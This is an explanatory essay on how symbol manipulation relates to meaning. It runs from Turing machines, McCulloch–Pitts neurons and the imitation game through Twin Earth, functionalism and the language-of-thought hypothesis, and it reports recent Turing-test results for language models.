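# Symbols, syntax and semantics: computational, connectionist and dynamical accounts of the mind from Turing to language models

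## Symbols, rules and meaning: the terms of the dispute

A digital computer changes symbols according to rules. The symbols may be ink marks, holes in a card or voltages in a chip, and the machine responds only to physical differences between them, such as shape. What the symbols stand for does not affect the process, although people read the results as bank balances and weather forecasts. This raises the question of where meaning could come from.

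The symbols in a pocket calculator get their meaning from its users. It is harder to say where meaning comes from if human thinking works on the same principle. Thomas Hobbes had this idea in 1651, when he wrote that reasoning "is but reckoning", and the philosopher John Haugeland, in *Semantic engines* (1981), gives one reason why it took three centuries to catch on. Good reasoning depends on what thoughts mean, so it seemed that something inside the head had to understand the thoughts in order to apply the rules to them. But this inner reader would itself have to think, so the theory explained thinking by assuming it. Computers offered a way to avoid this circularity, since a chess program can follow rules without an inner reader to understand them. But if no part of the machine has to understand the symbols, it is unclear whether they mean anything to the machine.

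### One set of rules, two readings

The *syntax* of a system consists of the shapes of its symbols and the rules for combining and changing them, and these rules are defined without reference to meaning. Its *semantics* is what the symbols mean, what they refer to, or what claims they express.

For his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invented a tiny system whose rules can be followed without knowing what its symbols mean. The symbols are p, q and the hyphen. A starting string consists of some number of hyphens, then p, a single hyphen, q, and one more hyphen than there were before the p. A single rule produces new strings from old ones by adding one hyphen to the middle group and one to the last. The strings below all come from one starting string, and Loyola Marymount University lists more of them in its teaching notes on formal systems.

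| String | Origin | As addition | As subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| `--p-q---` | starting string | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 = 3 − 1 |
| `--p--q----` | rule, once | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 = 4 − 2 |
| `--p---q-----` | rule, twice | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 = 5 − 3 |

A clerk who had never learned to count could produce such strings by copying hyphens. Anyone who knows arithmetic soon sees that they are correct sums, with p for "plus" and q for "equals". If x, y and z are the lengths of the three groups, a starting string has y = 1 and z = x + 1, so its sum is true. The rule turns x + y = z into x + (y + 1) = z + 1, which adds one to each side, so it never leads from a true sum to a false one. Every true sum of positive whole numbers can be reached by starting with the right x and applying the rule y − 1 times.

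But the strings are equally correct as subtractions. If p means "equals" and q means "taken from", then `--p---q-----` means "2 equals 3 taken from 5". The starting strings now mean x = (x + 1) − 1, which is true, and the rule turns x = z − y into x = (z + 1) − (y + 1), which is true whenever the first equation is. The rules and strings are the same under both readings, so a machine that printed the strings would go through the same steps whichever reading its owner had in mind, and inspecting its workings would not show which one that was.

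The two readings give p and q different meanings, and nothing in the rules favours either. The example is mild, though, because 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 = 5 − 3 hold in exactly the same circumstances, so a critic could object that both readings describe the same fact.

Rules restrict which readings fit. Hofstadter also considered a version with extra starting strings such as `--p-q--`, which on the addition reading gives the falsehood 2 + 1 = 2. As the Loyola Marymount University notes point out, such strings come out true if q means "is greater than or equal to". In a harder case from Haugeland, a machine prints the ten digits and the signs +, −, ×, ÷ and = in what looks like a jumble, for example `=5=1÷`. There are over a trillion ways to assign the usual fifteen meanings to the fifteen symbols, and most of them yield gibberish. In one of Haugeland's readings, = stands for one, 5 for plus, 1 for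 equals and ÷ for two. The string becomes 1 + 1 = 2, and the machine's other outputs also come out true. He takes this as a sign that the reading is more than an arbitrary label, because it lets one use facts about numbers to predict what the machine will print next. He also holds that nothing in the symbols themselves makes one reading preferable to another, so someone has to find the good one.

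"Shape" is a loose term here. Haugeland observes that peg solitaire stays the same game when marbles or even helicopters replace the pegs. He also describes a game with thirty-three dominoes and two baskets that has the same structure, move for move. Only the differences that the rules depend on count as syntax, which is also why one program can run on very different hardware.

### What a thought is about

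Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*, and the bare hyphens seem to lack it. In an example from Speaks's *Intentionality* (2007), the belief that the weather in South Bend is dreary is about South Bend. Intentionality has no special connection with intentions, since the memory of having bought milk is about milk just as the intention to buy it is.

Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, claiming that all mental states, and only mental states, have intentionality. He also noticed that it is an odd relation, because its object need not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality* contrasts it with kissing. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if both of them exist, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed. Meaning is therefore distinct from reference, since a name such as "Zeus" can be meaningful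 without referring to anything.

A car's fuel gauge is about the petrol in the tank but has no mind, which is a problem for Brentano's claim that only minds have intentionality. The usual answer is to distinguish *original* from *derived* meaning. The word "eggs" on a shopping list has derived meaning, because it is about eggs only through the way shoppers use it. The shopper's wish for eggs, on this view, has original meaning, because it is about eggs without anyone having to interpret it. Hofstadter's strings have derived meaning at best. John Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980, in which a person follows rules for Chinese characters without knowing any Chinese, is meant to show that running a program can never provide more than derived meaning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle insisted that original meaning, which he calls "intrinsic",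 was the point at issue.

It is less obvious what a thing needs to have original meaning, and theories of content have tried to answer this since the 1980s. Haugeland doubted that one could deny original meaning to a machine simply because it was a machine. A book does not act on or defend the sentences printed in it, which is one reason people attribute the opinions to its author. A robot that acted on its opinions, defended them and gave them up when the evidence went against them would seem to have opinions of its own. This argument appeals to how things would seem, and Searle's followers would not accept it.

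The *content* of a representation is what it means, and its *vehicle* is the physical thing that carries that meaning. Frances Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, describes the vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behaviour. The Brains Blog's *First mention of 'content/vehicle' distinction?* quotes a 1992 example from Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne: a person can shout the words "softly, on tiptoe" at the top of their lungs. The loudness belongs to the vehicle and the softness to the content. Arguing that a computer's states can be about only ones and zeros because the machine contains nothing else confuses the two, since a brain made of cells can think about things other than cells.

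Researchers who study artificial neural networks have adopted this vocabulary. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out how trained networks do what they do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks what would make a given vehicle in such a network represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several sciences use the word "representation", is more cautious about terms. It uses "internal states" for measured activity in a brain or a network, and leaves open which of these states count as representations.

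### Twin Earth

The content of a thought is *narrow* if it depends only on what is inside the thinker, so that an exact duplicate of the thinker would share it. It is *wide* if it also depends on the thinker's surroundings and history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* illustrates the distinction with a penny. Narrow content is like the penny's shape, which depends only on the penny, while wide content is like the penny's being in someone's pocket, which also depends on its surroundings.

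Someone who is afraid of ghosts stays out of the cellar whether or not there are any ghosts. The content that explains this behaviour looks narrow. Before the 1970s most philosophers would have assumed that all content was narrow.

The best-known argument against them comes from Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, almost exactly like Earth. Its people speak English, and they call the liquid in their lakes "water". It looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a different, complicated chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. In 1750, no chemist on either planet could have told XYZ from H₂O. An Earthman of that time, Oscar, has a counterpart on Twin Earth with the same feelings, the same inner monologue and matching beliefs about the stuff he calls "water". Putnam argues that Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his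 counterpart's to XYZ, because people use "water" for whatever is the same liquid as the samples around them. It may take science a long time to find out which liquid that is. Putnam concludes that meanings "just ain't in the head", since the two men's words refer to different things although nothing in their heads differs.

The story has a well-known flaw. Human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar's counterpart could not be an exact duplicate of him. Putnam's other examples avoid this problem. He says that his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech, yet his word "elm" refers to elms because some people in his community can tell the trees apart. Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts in 1979. He imagined a patient who believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. The belief is false because arthritis is a disease of the joints. If the patient had grown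 up, unchanged on the inside, among people who used "arthritis" for rheumatic ailments in general, he would have had a different belief, and it might have been true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Gabriel Segal's replies to these arguments. Segal denies that Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis. He also points to concepts such as *ghost* and *phlogiston*, which people reason with although nothing in the world corresponds to them. Many philosophers take a middle position, on which beliefs have both wide content, which determines what they refer to, and narrow content, which explains why Oscar and his counterpart both walk to the well when they are thirsty.

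For machines, the distinction affects where to look for meaning. If content is wide, it depends partly on a program's history and its connections with the world, which even a complete description of the program leaves out. If content is narrow, those connections cannot supply it. Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, observes that Searle means narrow content, which a brain would keep even in a vat, so attaching a camera to the computer does not answer him. Two people can easily disagree about whether a computer's symbols mean anything while one is talking about narrow content and the other about wide.

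*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) takes the narrow side on conscious states. A string of bits, like Hofstadter's hyphens, can be read in many ways and needs an outside decoder. The paper argues that the brain state of someone who sees a red square could not equally well encode a green triangle. This contrast assumes that the brain state alone fixes the experience. Even if it does, Putnam's conclusion about "water" is unaffected, because it concerns what a word refers to, not what anything looks like.

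### Four questions

Arguments about machines and meaning often confuse four questions: whether a state refers to anything, whether a system understands, whether it is conscious, and whether it behaves intelligently. Ordinary cases show that these questions differ. A road sign refers to a town but understands nothing. Readers of Greek myths understand the name "Zeus", although it refers to no one. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, so a belief can keep its content while the person who holds it is unconscious. A toothache is clearly conscious, but philosophers disagree about whether it is about anything. Many have thought it is not, Speaks reports, while others take pain to represent a part of the body as damaged.

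Intelligent behaviour is the easiest of the four to observe, and Haugeland sorted the critics of thinking machines by their attitude to it. Some hold that a machine might act exactly as though it understood and still be a "hollow shell", because it lacked, for example, consciousness or original meaning. Others expect the behaviour to fall short. Someone could similarly object that a drink made from coal tar would not be wine, however it tasted, or that it would never taste like wine. In 1981 Haugeland thought the objection about behaviour much more likely to succeed. It has lost much of its force now that language models carry on ordinary conversation, which he had given as an example of a hard task. Their success does not refute the "hollow shell" critics, who had already accepted that a machine might behave as though it understood.

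The four answers may still be connected. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle identifies original meaning with conscious meaning, so on his view a system without consciousness could not have thoughts about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* treats it as an open question whether consciousness or intentionality depends on the other. Anyone who argues from good conversation to understanding, or from a lack of consciousness to a lack of reference, needs a further premise to connect them, and the disagreement is usually about that premise.

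### Three accounts of thinking

On the *classical account*, thinking is manipulating structured mental symbols according to rules. A symbol for Clyde and a symbol for elephants can combine into a complex expression, much as words combine into a sentence, and the rules apply to the structure of that expression. In setting out this view, Chalmers stresses that each basic symbol stands for something.

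*Connectionism* is the view that networks of simple units are the best models of cognition, and that these networks learn by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections between units. A concept typically corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, each of which takes part in many other patterns, so no single unit has to stand for a concept such as "elephant".

The *dynamical account* describes cognition with equations for how coupled quantities change over time, as a physicist would describe two pendulums hanging from the same beam. The quantities may belong to the brain, the body or the surroundings. Some supporters doubt that a good description of this kind would mention symbols.

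## 1936 to 1956: Turing machines, logical neurons and Turing's test

In 1936 a computer was a person who calculated for a living, following a fixed procedure with pencil and paper. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, the English mathematician Alan Turing (1936) described an imaginary machine that could do the same work. His description made precise the idea of following rules based only on the shapes of symbols, and the classical account of thinking grew out of it.

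### Adding 2 and 3

The machine has an unlimited paper tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. A head scans one square at a time, and it can print or erase a symbol there and move one square left or right. At any moment the machine is in one of a finite number of states. A table of instructions specifies what the head does and which state comes next for each combination of state and scanned symbol.

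Turing's first example of a machine prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever. A machine that adds is about as simple. Suppose the tape holds two strokes, a blank and three strokes, and the machine starts in state A with its head on the leftmost stroke.

| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stroke | move right | A |
| A | blank | print a stroke, move right | B |
| B | stroke | move right | B |
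| B | blank | move left | C |
| C | stroke | erase it | stop |

The run takes eight steps. Brackets mark the scanned square, and an underscore is a blank.

| Steps taken | State | Tape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | `[I] I _ I I I _` |
| 2 | A | `I I [_] I I I _` |
| 3 | B | `I I I [I] I I _` |
| 6 | B | `I I I I I I [_]` |
| 7 | C | `I I I I I [I] _` |
| 8 | stop | `I I I I I [_] _` |

Filling the gap makes six strokes, and erasing the last one leaves five. The same table adds any two positive whole numbers, since it always writes one stroke and erases one.

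The table does not mention numbers, though. Some textbooks use one stroke for zero, so that zero leaves a mark on the tape, and two strokes for one. On that convention, the run above starts with 1 and 2 and ends with 4, so the machine computes x + y + 1. Because the two conventions give the machine different functions to compute, a critic cannot say that they describe the same fact, as one could of the two readings of Hofstadter's hyphens.

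### One machine for every table

Turing showed how to write any such table as a string of letters, and then as a whole number. The number for his machine that alternates 0 and 1 has 47 digits. He then designed a *universal machine*, which starts with the description of another machine on its tape and prints whatever that machine would have printed. It keeps a record of the other machine's tape and state, searches the description for the instruction that matches them, writes out the resulting tape and state, and repeats. One machine can therefore compute whatever any of the others can if it has the right description on its tape, which is the principle behind software.

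The same trick shows a limit on what machines can do. Turing's machines print digits, and a good one never stops printing them. Suppose a machine D could determine from any machine's description whether that machine was good. One could then build a machine H that goes through the whole numbers in order and uses D to reject those that do not describe a good machine. For the first number that passes, H copies down the first digit printed by the machine it describes, for the second number the second digit, and so on. Each of these steps ends, so H is itself a good machine and its own number must pass, say in the nth place. H then has to copy down its own nth digit. To find it, H must simulate itself up to the point where it looks for its nth digit, which requires another simulation, and so on without end. H therefore prints no more digits, so it is not a good machine. This contradiction means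 D cannot exist.

The better-known *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, and no program can do this correctly in every case. Some people have concluded from this that minds can do something machines cannot. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits.

### What the Church–Turing thesis claims

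The *Church–Turing thesis* states that a Turing machine can compute every function whose values a person could work out by following a fixed, finite list of explicit instructions, using no ingenuity and as much time and paper as needed. The American logician Alonzo Church had just proposed a different definition of calculability, and Turing outlined a proof that it covers the same functions as his own.

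The thesis cannot be proved as a theorem, because "what a person could work out by following instructions" is not a mathematical notion. Turing conceded that arguments for it must be "appeals to intuition". His main argument breaks down what a person does when computing. The paper can be treated as a strip of squares. The stock of symbols must be finite, because among infinitely many some would be too alike to tell apart. The person takes in only a few squares at a glance, which is why nobody can distinguish 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999 without counting. For similar reasons, only a finite number of states of mind matter. Each step then consists of changing a symbol or shifting attention a short distance, perhaps with a change in state of mind, and a machine can do all of this.

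People often confuse the thesis with the much stronger claim that every physical process, or every mental one, is computable. Turing's argument gives no support to that claim, since it concerns a person who is deliberately working by rule. It leaves open what a brain does the rest of the time. In 1950 Turing wrote that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine", because a small error in the size of a nerve impulse may make a large difference to what follows. (Whether networks with continuous values can compute more than his machines became a subject of its own in the 1990s.)

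Turing argued only that a digital computer could imitate a continuous machine well enough to escape detection. If the continuous machine gave slightly varying values for π, the computer could choose at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16 with suitable probabilities. Even a perfect simulation would not make the original process a computation, just as simulating a storm on a computer does not show that the storm follows a program.

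### What logic had shown about form

Logic offered a more direct reason to think that shape could do the work of meaning. *First-order logic* is a formal language with names, predicates, words such as "not" and "if", and the expressions "every" and "some". Here is a short derivation in it:

1. ∀x (Ex → Gx)
2. Ec
3. Ec → Gc
4. Gc

Line 3 comes from line 1 by removing "∀x" and replacing x with c. Line 4 comes from lines 2 and 3 by a rule that lets one write whatever follows the arrow if what precedes it is already on its own line. A clerk could do both by looking at the marks. If E means "is an elephant", G means "is grey" and c is Clyde, the clerk has inferred that Clyde is grey from the premises that every elephant is grey and that Clyde is an elephant.

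An *interpretation* supplies a collection of objects, picks out one of them for each name and assigns a set of them to each predicate. A conclusion φ is a valid consequence of premises Γ, written Γ ⊨ φ, if it is true in every interpretation that makes all the premises true. The notation Γ ⊢ φ means that the rules lead from Γ to φ. A set of rules is *sound* if Γ ⊢ φ guarantees Γ ⊨ φ, and *complete* if Γ ⊨ φ guarantees Γ ⊢ φ. The usual rules for first-order logic are both. Soundness is fairly easy to check, and Kurt Gödel proved completeness in his doctoral thesis of 1929. (His more famous incompleteness theorem concerns arithmetic and does not conflict with this one.)

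So rules that respond only to the shape of symbols, not their meaning, yield all the valid consequences and no others. Turing added that a machine could apply these rules, working through the possible proofs one by one so that every provable formula would eventually turn up. It could not always determine that a formula was unprovable, so he answered no to the *Entscheidungsproblem*, David Hilbert's question of whether a general method could decide what is provable. If thoughts have logical structure, a brain or a computer might reason well by applying such rules, without needing Hobbes's inner reader to understand the symbols.

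The theorem doesn't explain where meanings come from. It covers every interpretation, so the derivation above is just as valid if E means "is a prime greater than two", G means "is odd" and c is seven. As with Hofstadter's hyphens, the rules don't pick out one reading. Adding premises rules out some readings but often leaves unintended ones. In the 1930s Thoralf Skolem showed that even the set of all first-order truths about the whole numbers also fits structures with extra "numbers". Syntax can carry truth from premises to conclusions once the symbols have an interpretation.

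### Neurons as logic gates

Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a young logician, applied this logic to the brain in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). Their idealised neuron either fires or stays silent at each tick of a clock. Some of its inputs excite it, and any active inhibitory input silences it. If x₁ to xₙ are the excitatory inputs, each 1 or 0, and θ is the neuron's threshold, then its output y is

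y(t + 1) = 1 if x₁(t) + … + xₙ(t) ≥ θ and no inhibitory input fires at t; otherwise y(t + 1) = 0.

With two excitatory inputs, a threshold of 1 gives "or" and a threshold of 2 gives "and". An inhibitory input supplies "not".

McCulloch and Pitts used such neurons to explain an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, while one that stays there feels cold. A slightly simplified version of their circuit has two receptors and four further units:

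- The relay copies the cold receptor one tick later.
- The stop unit takes excitation from the relay and inhibition from the cold receptor, with a threshold of 1.
- The heat unit takes excitation from the stop unit and from the heat receptor, with a threshold of 1.
- The cold unit takes excitation from the relay and the cold receptor, with a threshold of 2.

A cold touch lasting one tick has this effect:

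| Tick | Cold receptor | Relay | Stop unit | Heat unit | Cold unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the object stays, the cold receptor goes on firing and silences the stop unit. From tick 3 the relay and the receptor together reach the cold unit's threshold. (The circuit also gives a flash of heat when a long touch ends.)

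McCulloch and Pitts treated each firing of a neuron as the proposition that whatever normally makes it fire has just happened. This gives the units a meaning, but that meaning comes from what the receptors respond to. The wiring would be the same if the receptors responded to red and green light instead.

Artificial neural networks thus began as logic devices. Their designers chose every connection, and the networks did not learn. McCulloch and Pitts held that a network with a tape to write on could compute what a Turing machine can. In 1945 John von Neumann used their logical neurons to describe the circuits of the EDVAC, an early design for a computer that stores its program in memory. In 1956 the logician Stephen Kleene published a proof that networks without a tape are equivalent to machines with a fixed, finite memory. Networks and symbols were not yet competing models of the mind.

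### Turing's paper machine

Turing came closer to learning networks in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he wrote for the National Physical Laboratory in 1948 that was not published until 1968. His "unorganised machines" consist of simple units connected at random. Each unit has two inputs and outputs 0 if both are 1; otherwise it outputs 1. In one version, every connection has a switch that a trainer can set to pass or block a signal. Turing suggested that an infant's cortex is an unorganised machine that education organises. The units were still logic gates, but training would organise the network, a task McCulloch and Pitts left to the designer.

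In his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", Turing described a "paper machine", a program that a person carries out by hand. Someone with paper, a pencil, an eraser and enough discipline can do whatever a universal machine does. Turing proposed an experiment in which a weak chess player faces an unidentified opponent, either another weak player or a person working a chess program on paper. He wrote that he had tried a version of this and that it could be quite hard to tell which opponent it was. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, considers the experiment the first, restricted form of the Turing test. The person working the program need not understand the purpose of any move, and Searle used someone in this position in his Chinese Room thought experiment in 1980.

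### The imitation game

Turing's 1950 paper opens with the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss and replaced with a game. In the original version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asks what happens when a machine takes the man's place. In the version people usually describe now, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

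Turing conceded that a machine might think in some way of its own and still fail the test. Failure would therefore not show that a machine could not think, though a pass was supposed to be good evidence that it could. In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks the witness to add 34957 to 70764, and the witness pauses for thirty seconds before giving an answer that is too small by a hundred. Turing later explained that a well-programmed machine would make such mistakes on purpose. He also remarked that a machine can reach a false conclusion only if its output has "some meaning", but he did not explain where that meaning comes from.

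The objection most closely related to meaning came from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In a 1949 lecture, he refused to equate machine and brain until a machine could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols", and also know that it had written it.

Turing answers that nobody applies this standard to other people. Strictly, the only way to be sure that someone thinks is to be that person, so a consistent Jefferson would have to doubt everyone else's mind too, but people normally follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Examiners also ask questions to find out whether a student understands a poem or has learned it "parrot fashion". Turing imagines a machine being questioned this way about the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". It rejects "a spring day" because the line would not scan, and "a winter's day" because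 nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubts that Jefferson would call such a machine an "easy contrivance".

This is a strong reply to anyone who demands certainty. It is weaker against someone who infers that other people think from their similar bodies and brains, because that evidence is missing for a computer. An oral examination distinguishes a student who understands from one who has memorised the answers, but it was never designed to distinguish beings that understand from things that do not. Turing expected this sort of resistance, and noted that once critics learn how a machine does something, they tend to find the method "really rather base". He also accepted that there are mysteries about consciousness, but held that one need not solve them to answer his question about the game.

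### Language models take the test

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report experiments they first circulated in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each round, an interrogator chatted on a split screen with one person and one machine for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Some of the language models received a "persona" prompt telling them to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The others received only background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention. In a later run with 205 new participants, every conversation lasted fifteen minutes, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which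 OpenAI had withdrawn.

| Machine | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

A machine indistinguishable from a person would score 50 per cent, so the models with a persona passed. GPT-4.5 scored significantly higher than the people it competed with. Turing's forecast set a lower threshold of 30 per cent, which two of the models exceeded even without a persona. ELIZA came close, with 27 per cent among the online workers, so Turing's threshold was not demanding.

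It is less clear what a pass measures. Turing's sample questions included chess and arithmetic, but interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games, and made small talk in 61 per cent. They took ignorance as a sign that a witness was human, and some even picked ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Jones and Bergen deny that tricks of style can explain the whole result, because a model has to seem more human than a real person in at least half of its games. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* accepts that machines have passed the test as Turing first conceived it, but treats this as one piece of evidence among many about whether chatbots are intelligent. The results do not answer Jefferson's objection, which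 was about what produces the words.

Passing also depends on the judge and the medium. Turing used typed messages so that voices would not give anyone away, and speech remains harder to fake. In the spoken tests of *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged no system to be human more than 38 per cent of the time in English, but they judged real speakers to be human 87 per cent of the time. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave software judges 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's typed conversations. The human interrogators had judged 55 per cent of these pairs correctly. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 judged 78 per cent correctly, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in text, judged 89 per cent correctly. GPTZero did worst against ELIZA, which it identified 59 per cent of the time, while Opus 4.6 identified ELIZA every time.

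## 1956 to 1980: the mind as a system of symbols

The adding machine's table doesn't specify what states A, B and C are physically. State B is whatever condition makes the machine move right when it reads a stroke, and move left and enter state C when it reads a blank. In 1960 Hilary Putnam suggested that mental states might be defined in the same way. His suggestion grew into *functionalism*, the view that a state counts as a pain or a belief because of its causal role: what causes it, how it affects other mental states and what behaviour it leads to.

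### Putnam and the octopus

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block illustrates the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. It accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

| Coin | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| nickel | give nothing, go to state 2 | give a Coke, go to state 1 |
| dime | give a Coke, stay in state 1 | give a Coke and a nickel, go to state 1 |

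One might call state 1 "wanting a dime" and state 2 "wanting a nickel". Gears or transistors could implement either state. No functionalist thinks that a Coke machine wants anything, but they make the same kind of claim about people, with a vastly larger table.

Functionalism differs from behaviourism, which identifies a desire with a disposition to behave in certain ways. Someone who wants a drink will walk to the kitchen only if they believe there is a drink there, so their behaviour depends on the belief as well as the desire. Functionalists therefore include other mental states in the causal role.

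In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam argues mainly against the theory that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. If the theory is right, mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all share one such state whenever they are in pain, and creatures that cannot feel pain must never have it. The same must hold for hunger and every other psychological state, so a single exception would refute the theory. Putnam admits that evolution could have produced the same brain state more than once, as it produced similar eyes in octopuses and mammals, but he thinks it much likelier that these animals share a functional organisation. For pain, this would include sensors that normally signal damage to the body, and a strong preference against receiving their signals.

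He offered this as a vague empirical hypothesis. As Chalmers points out, to conclude from it that the mind is a computer, one must also believe that a computation can capture any causal structure. The physicist Roger Penrose, for one, seems to reject that belief.

The simplest version, in which each mental state is one state of the table, also has trouble with simultaneous mental states. A machine is in only one state of its table at a time, but a person can be hungry, hear a tram and believe that Paris is in France all at once, so the table would need a separate state for every combination. The table would also leave the belief that Paris is in France unrelated to the belief that Lyon is in France. Symbols that combine into larger expressions avoid both problems.

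### Newell and Simon's hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had been writing programs that manipulate such expressions since the mid-1950s. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, which they gave in 1975 and published in 1976, they define a *physical symbol system*. It is a machine containing physical patterns, the symbols, which combine into expressions. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. Two further definitions connect the expressions to other things:

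- An expression *designates* an object if it enables the system to act on that object, or to behave in ways that depend on it.
- A system can *interpret* an expression that designates a process if having the expression enables it to carry that process out.

"Interpretation" here means something like running a line of a program. It has little to do with interpretations in logic.

Newell and Simon's *physical symbol system hypothesis* is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any such system, if large enough, can be organised to be intelligent. Newell and Simon compare the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease. Doctors who accepted that theory knew what kind of cause to look for before anyone had identified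 most of the germs.

Newell and Simon insist that only empirical evidence can settle the matter. To show that a symbol system is sufficient for intelligence, they point to programs that played chess, solved puzzles and handled some English. To show that it is necessary, they cite psychology, where researchers recorded people thinking aloud over a problem and then wrote programs that took similar steps. They also cite the lack of an equally detailed rival theory. That was a fair point in 1975, but neural networks supplied a rival within about ten years.

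The programs worked by generating possible solutions and testing them, which is hopeless without some way of choosing what to try. In Haugeland's chess example, a typical position allows 30 to 35 legal moves, so looking five full moves ahead means considering about a quadrillion possibilities. Considering only three moves at each turn reduces that to 59,049. Rules of thumb, or *heuristics*, must choose those three, and they will sometimes miss the best move.

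Newell and Simon date designation in computers to 1956, when they and others began to store information as lists containing the addresses of other lists. Colleagues kept asking which list held the actual data, and found it strange that there were only symbols designating other symbols. An address meets the definition of designation because the machine can use it to reach and change what is stored there, but it is much less clear how a symbol for Paris does. A computer in Pittsburgh cannot use the symbol to affect Paris, and its behaviour depends on Paris only through whoever typed in the facts.

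### Sentences in the head

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who had studied with Putnam, turned the idea into a theory of thought in *The Language of Thought* (1975). He held that people think in an inner language distinct from any spoken language. In his theory, believing, hoping and fearing that it will rain are different relations to the same inner sentence, which means "it will rain" and gives all three attitudes their content.

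The inner sentences have parts, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they fit together. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), treat this as the defining feature of classical theories, and use it to explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Thinking consists of operations on these structures. Someone who has the inner sentences "if it rains, the match is off" and "it rains" will tend to form "the match is off", because a process in the brain responds to the shape of the first two. The new sentence also follows logically from them.

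Oedipus shows why a symbol's shape matters to behaviour. He wants to marry Jocasta, and Jocasta is his mother, but he does not want to marry his mother. In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, a 1980 paper that Haugeland reprinted in his anthology *Mind Design*, Fodor explains this by the words Oedipus literally has in mind. "Jocasta" and "my mother" pick out the same woman, but they are different symbols, so one can lead to courtship and the other to horror.

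In his 1975 argument for the inner language, Fodor held that a child learning the word "chair" has to guess what it applies to and test the guess, and that the guess has to be framed in a language the child already has. If all learning works like this, the inner language must be innate and already able to express whatever anyone will ever learn to say, so people would be born with the means to think about carburettors. Critics took this as a sign that the account of learning was flawed.

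### Taking care of the syntax

Haugeland described what all these theories have in common. A *formal system* is a game with tokens, a starting position and rules for moving the tokens. An *automatic* formal system is a device that makes the moves itself. It is also *interpreted* when its tokens stand for something outside the game. The Open University's *Interpreted automatic formal systems* uses chess to show that a system can be automatic without being interpreted, since a machine can play chess but a bishop stands for nothing beyond the board. A calculator is interpreted because its tokens stand for numbers.

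On this basis Haugeland offers the motto "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". This holds if the starting expressions are true under the interpretation and the rules are sound, as they are in logic and arithmetic, which is why a machine that only manipulates digits can produce correct accounts.

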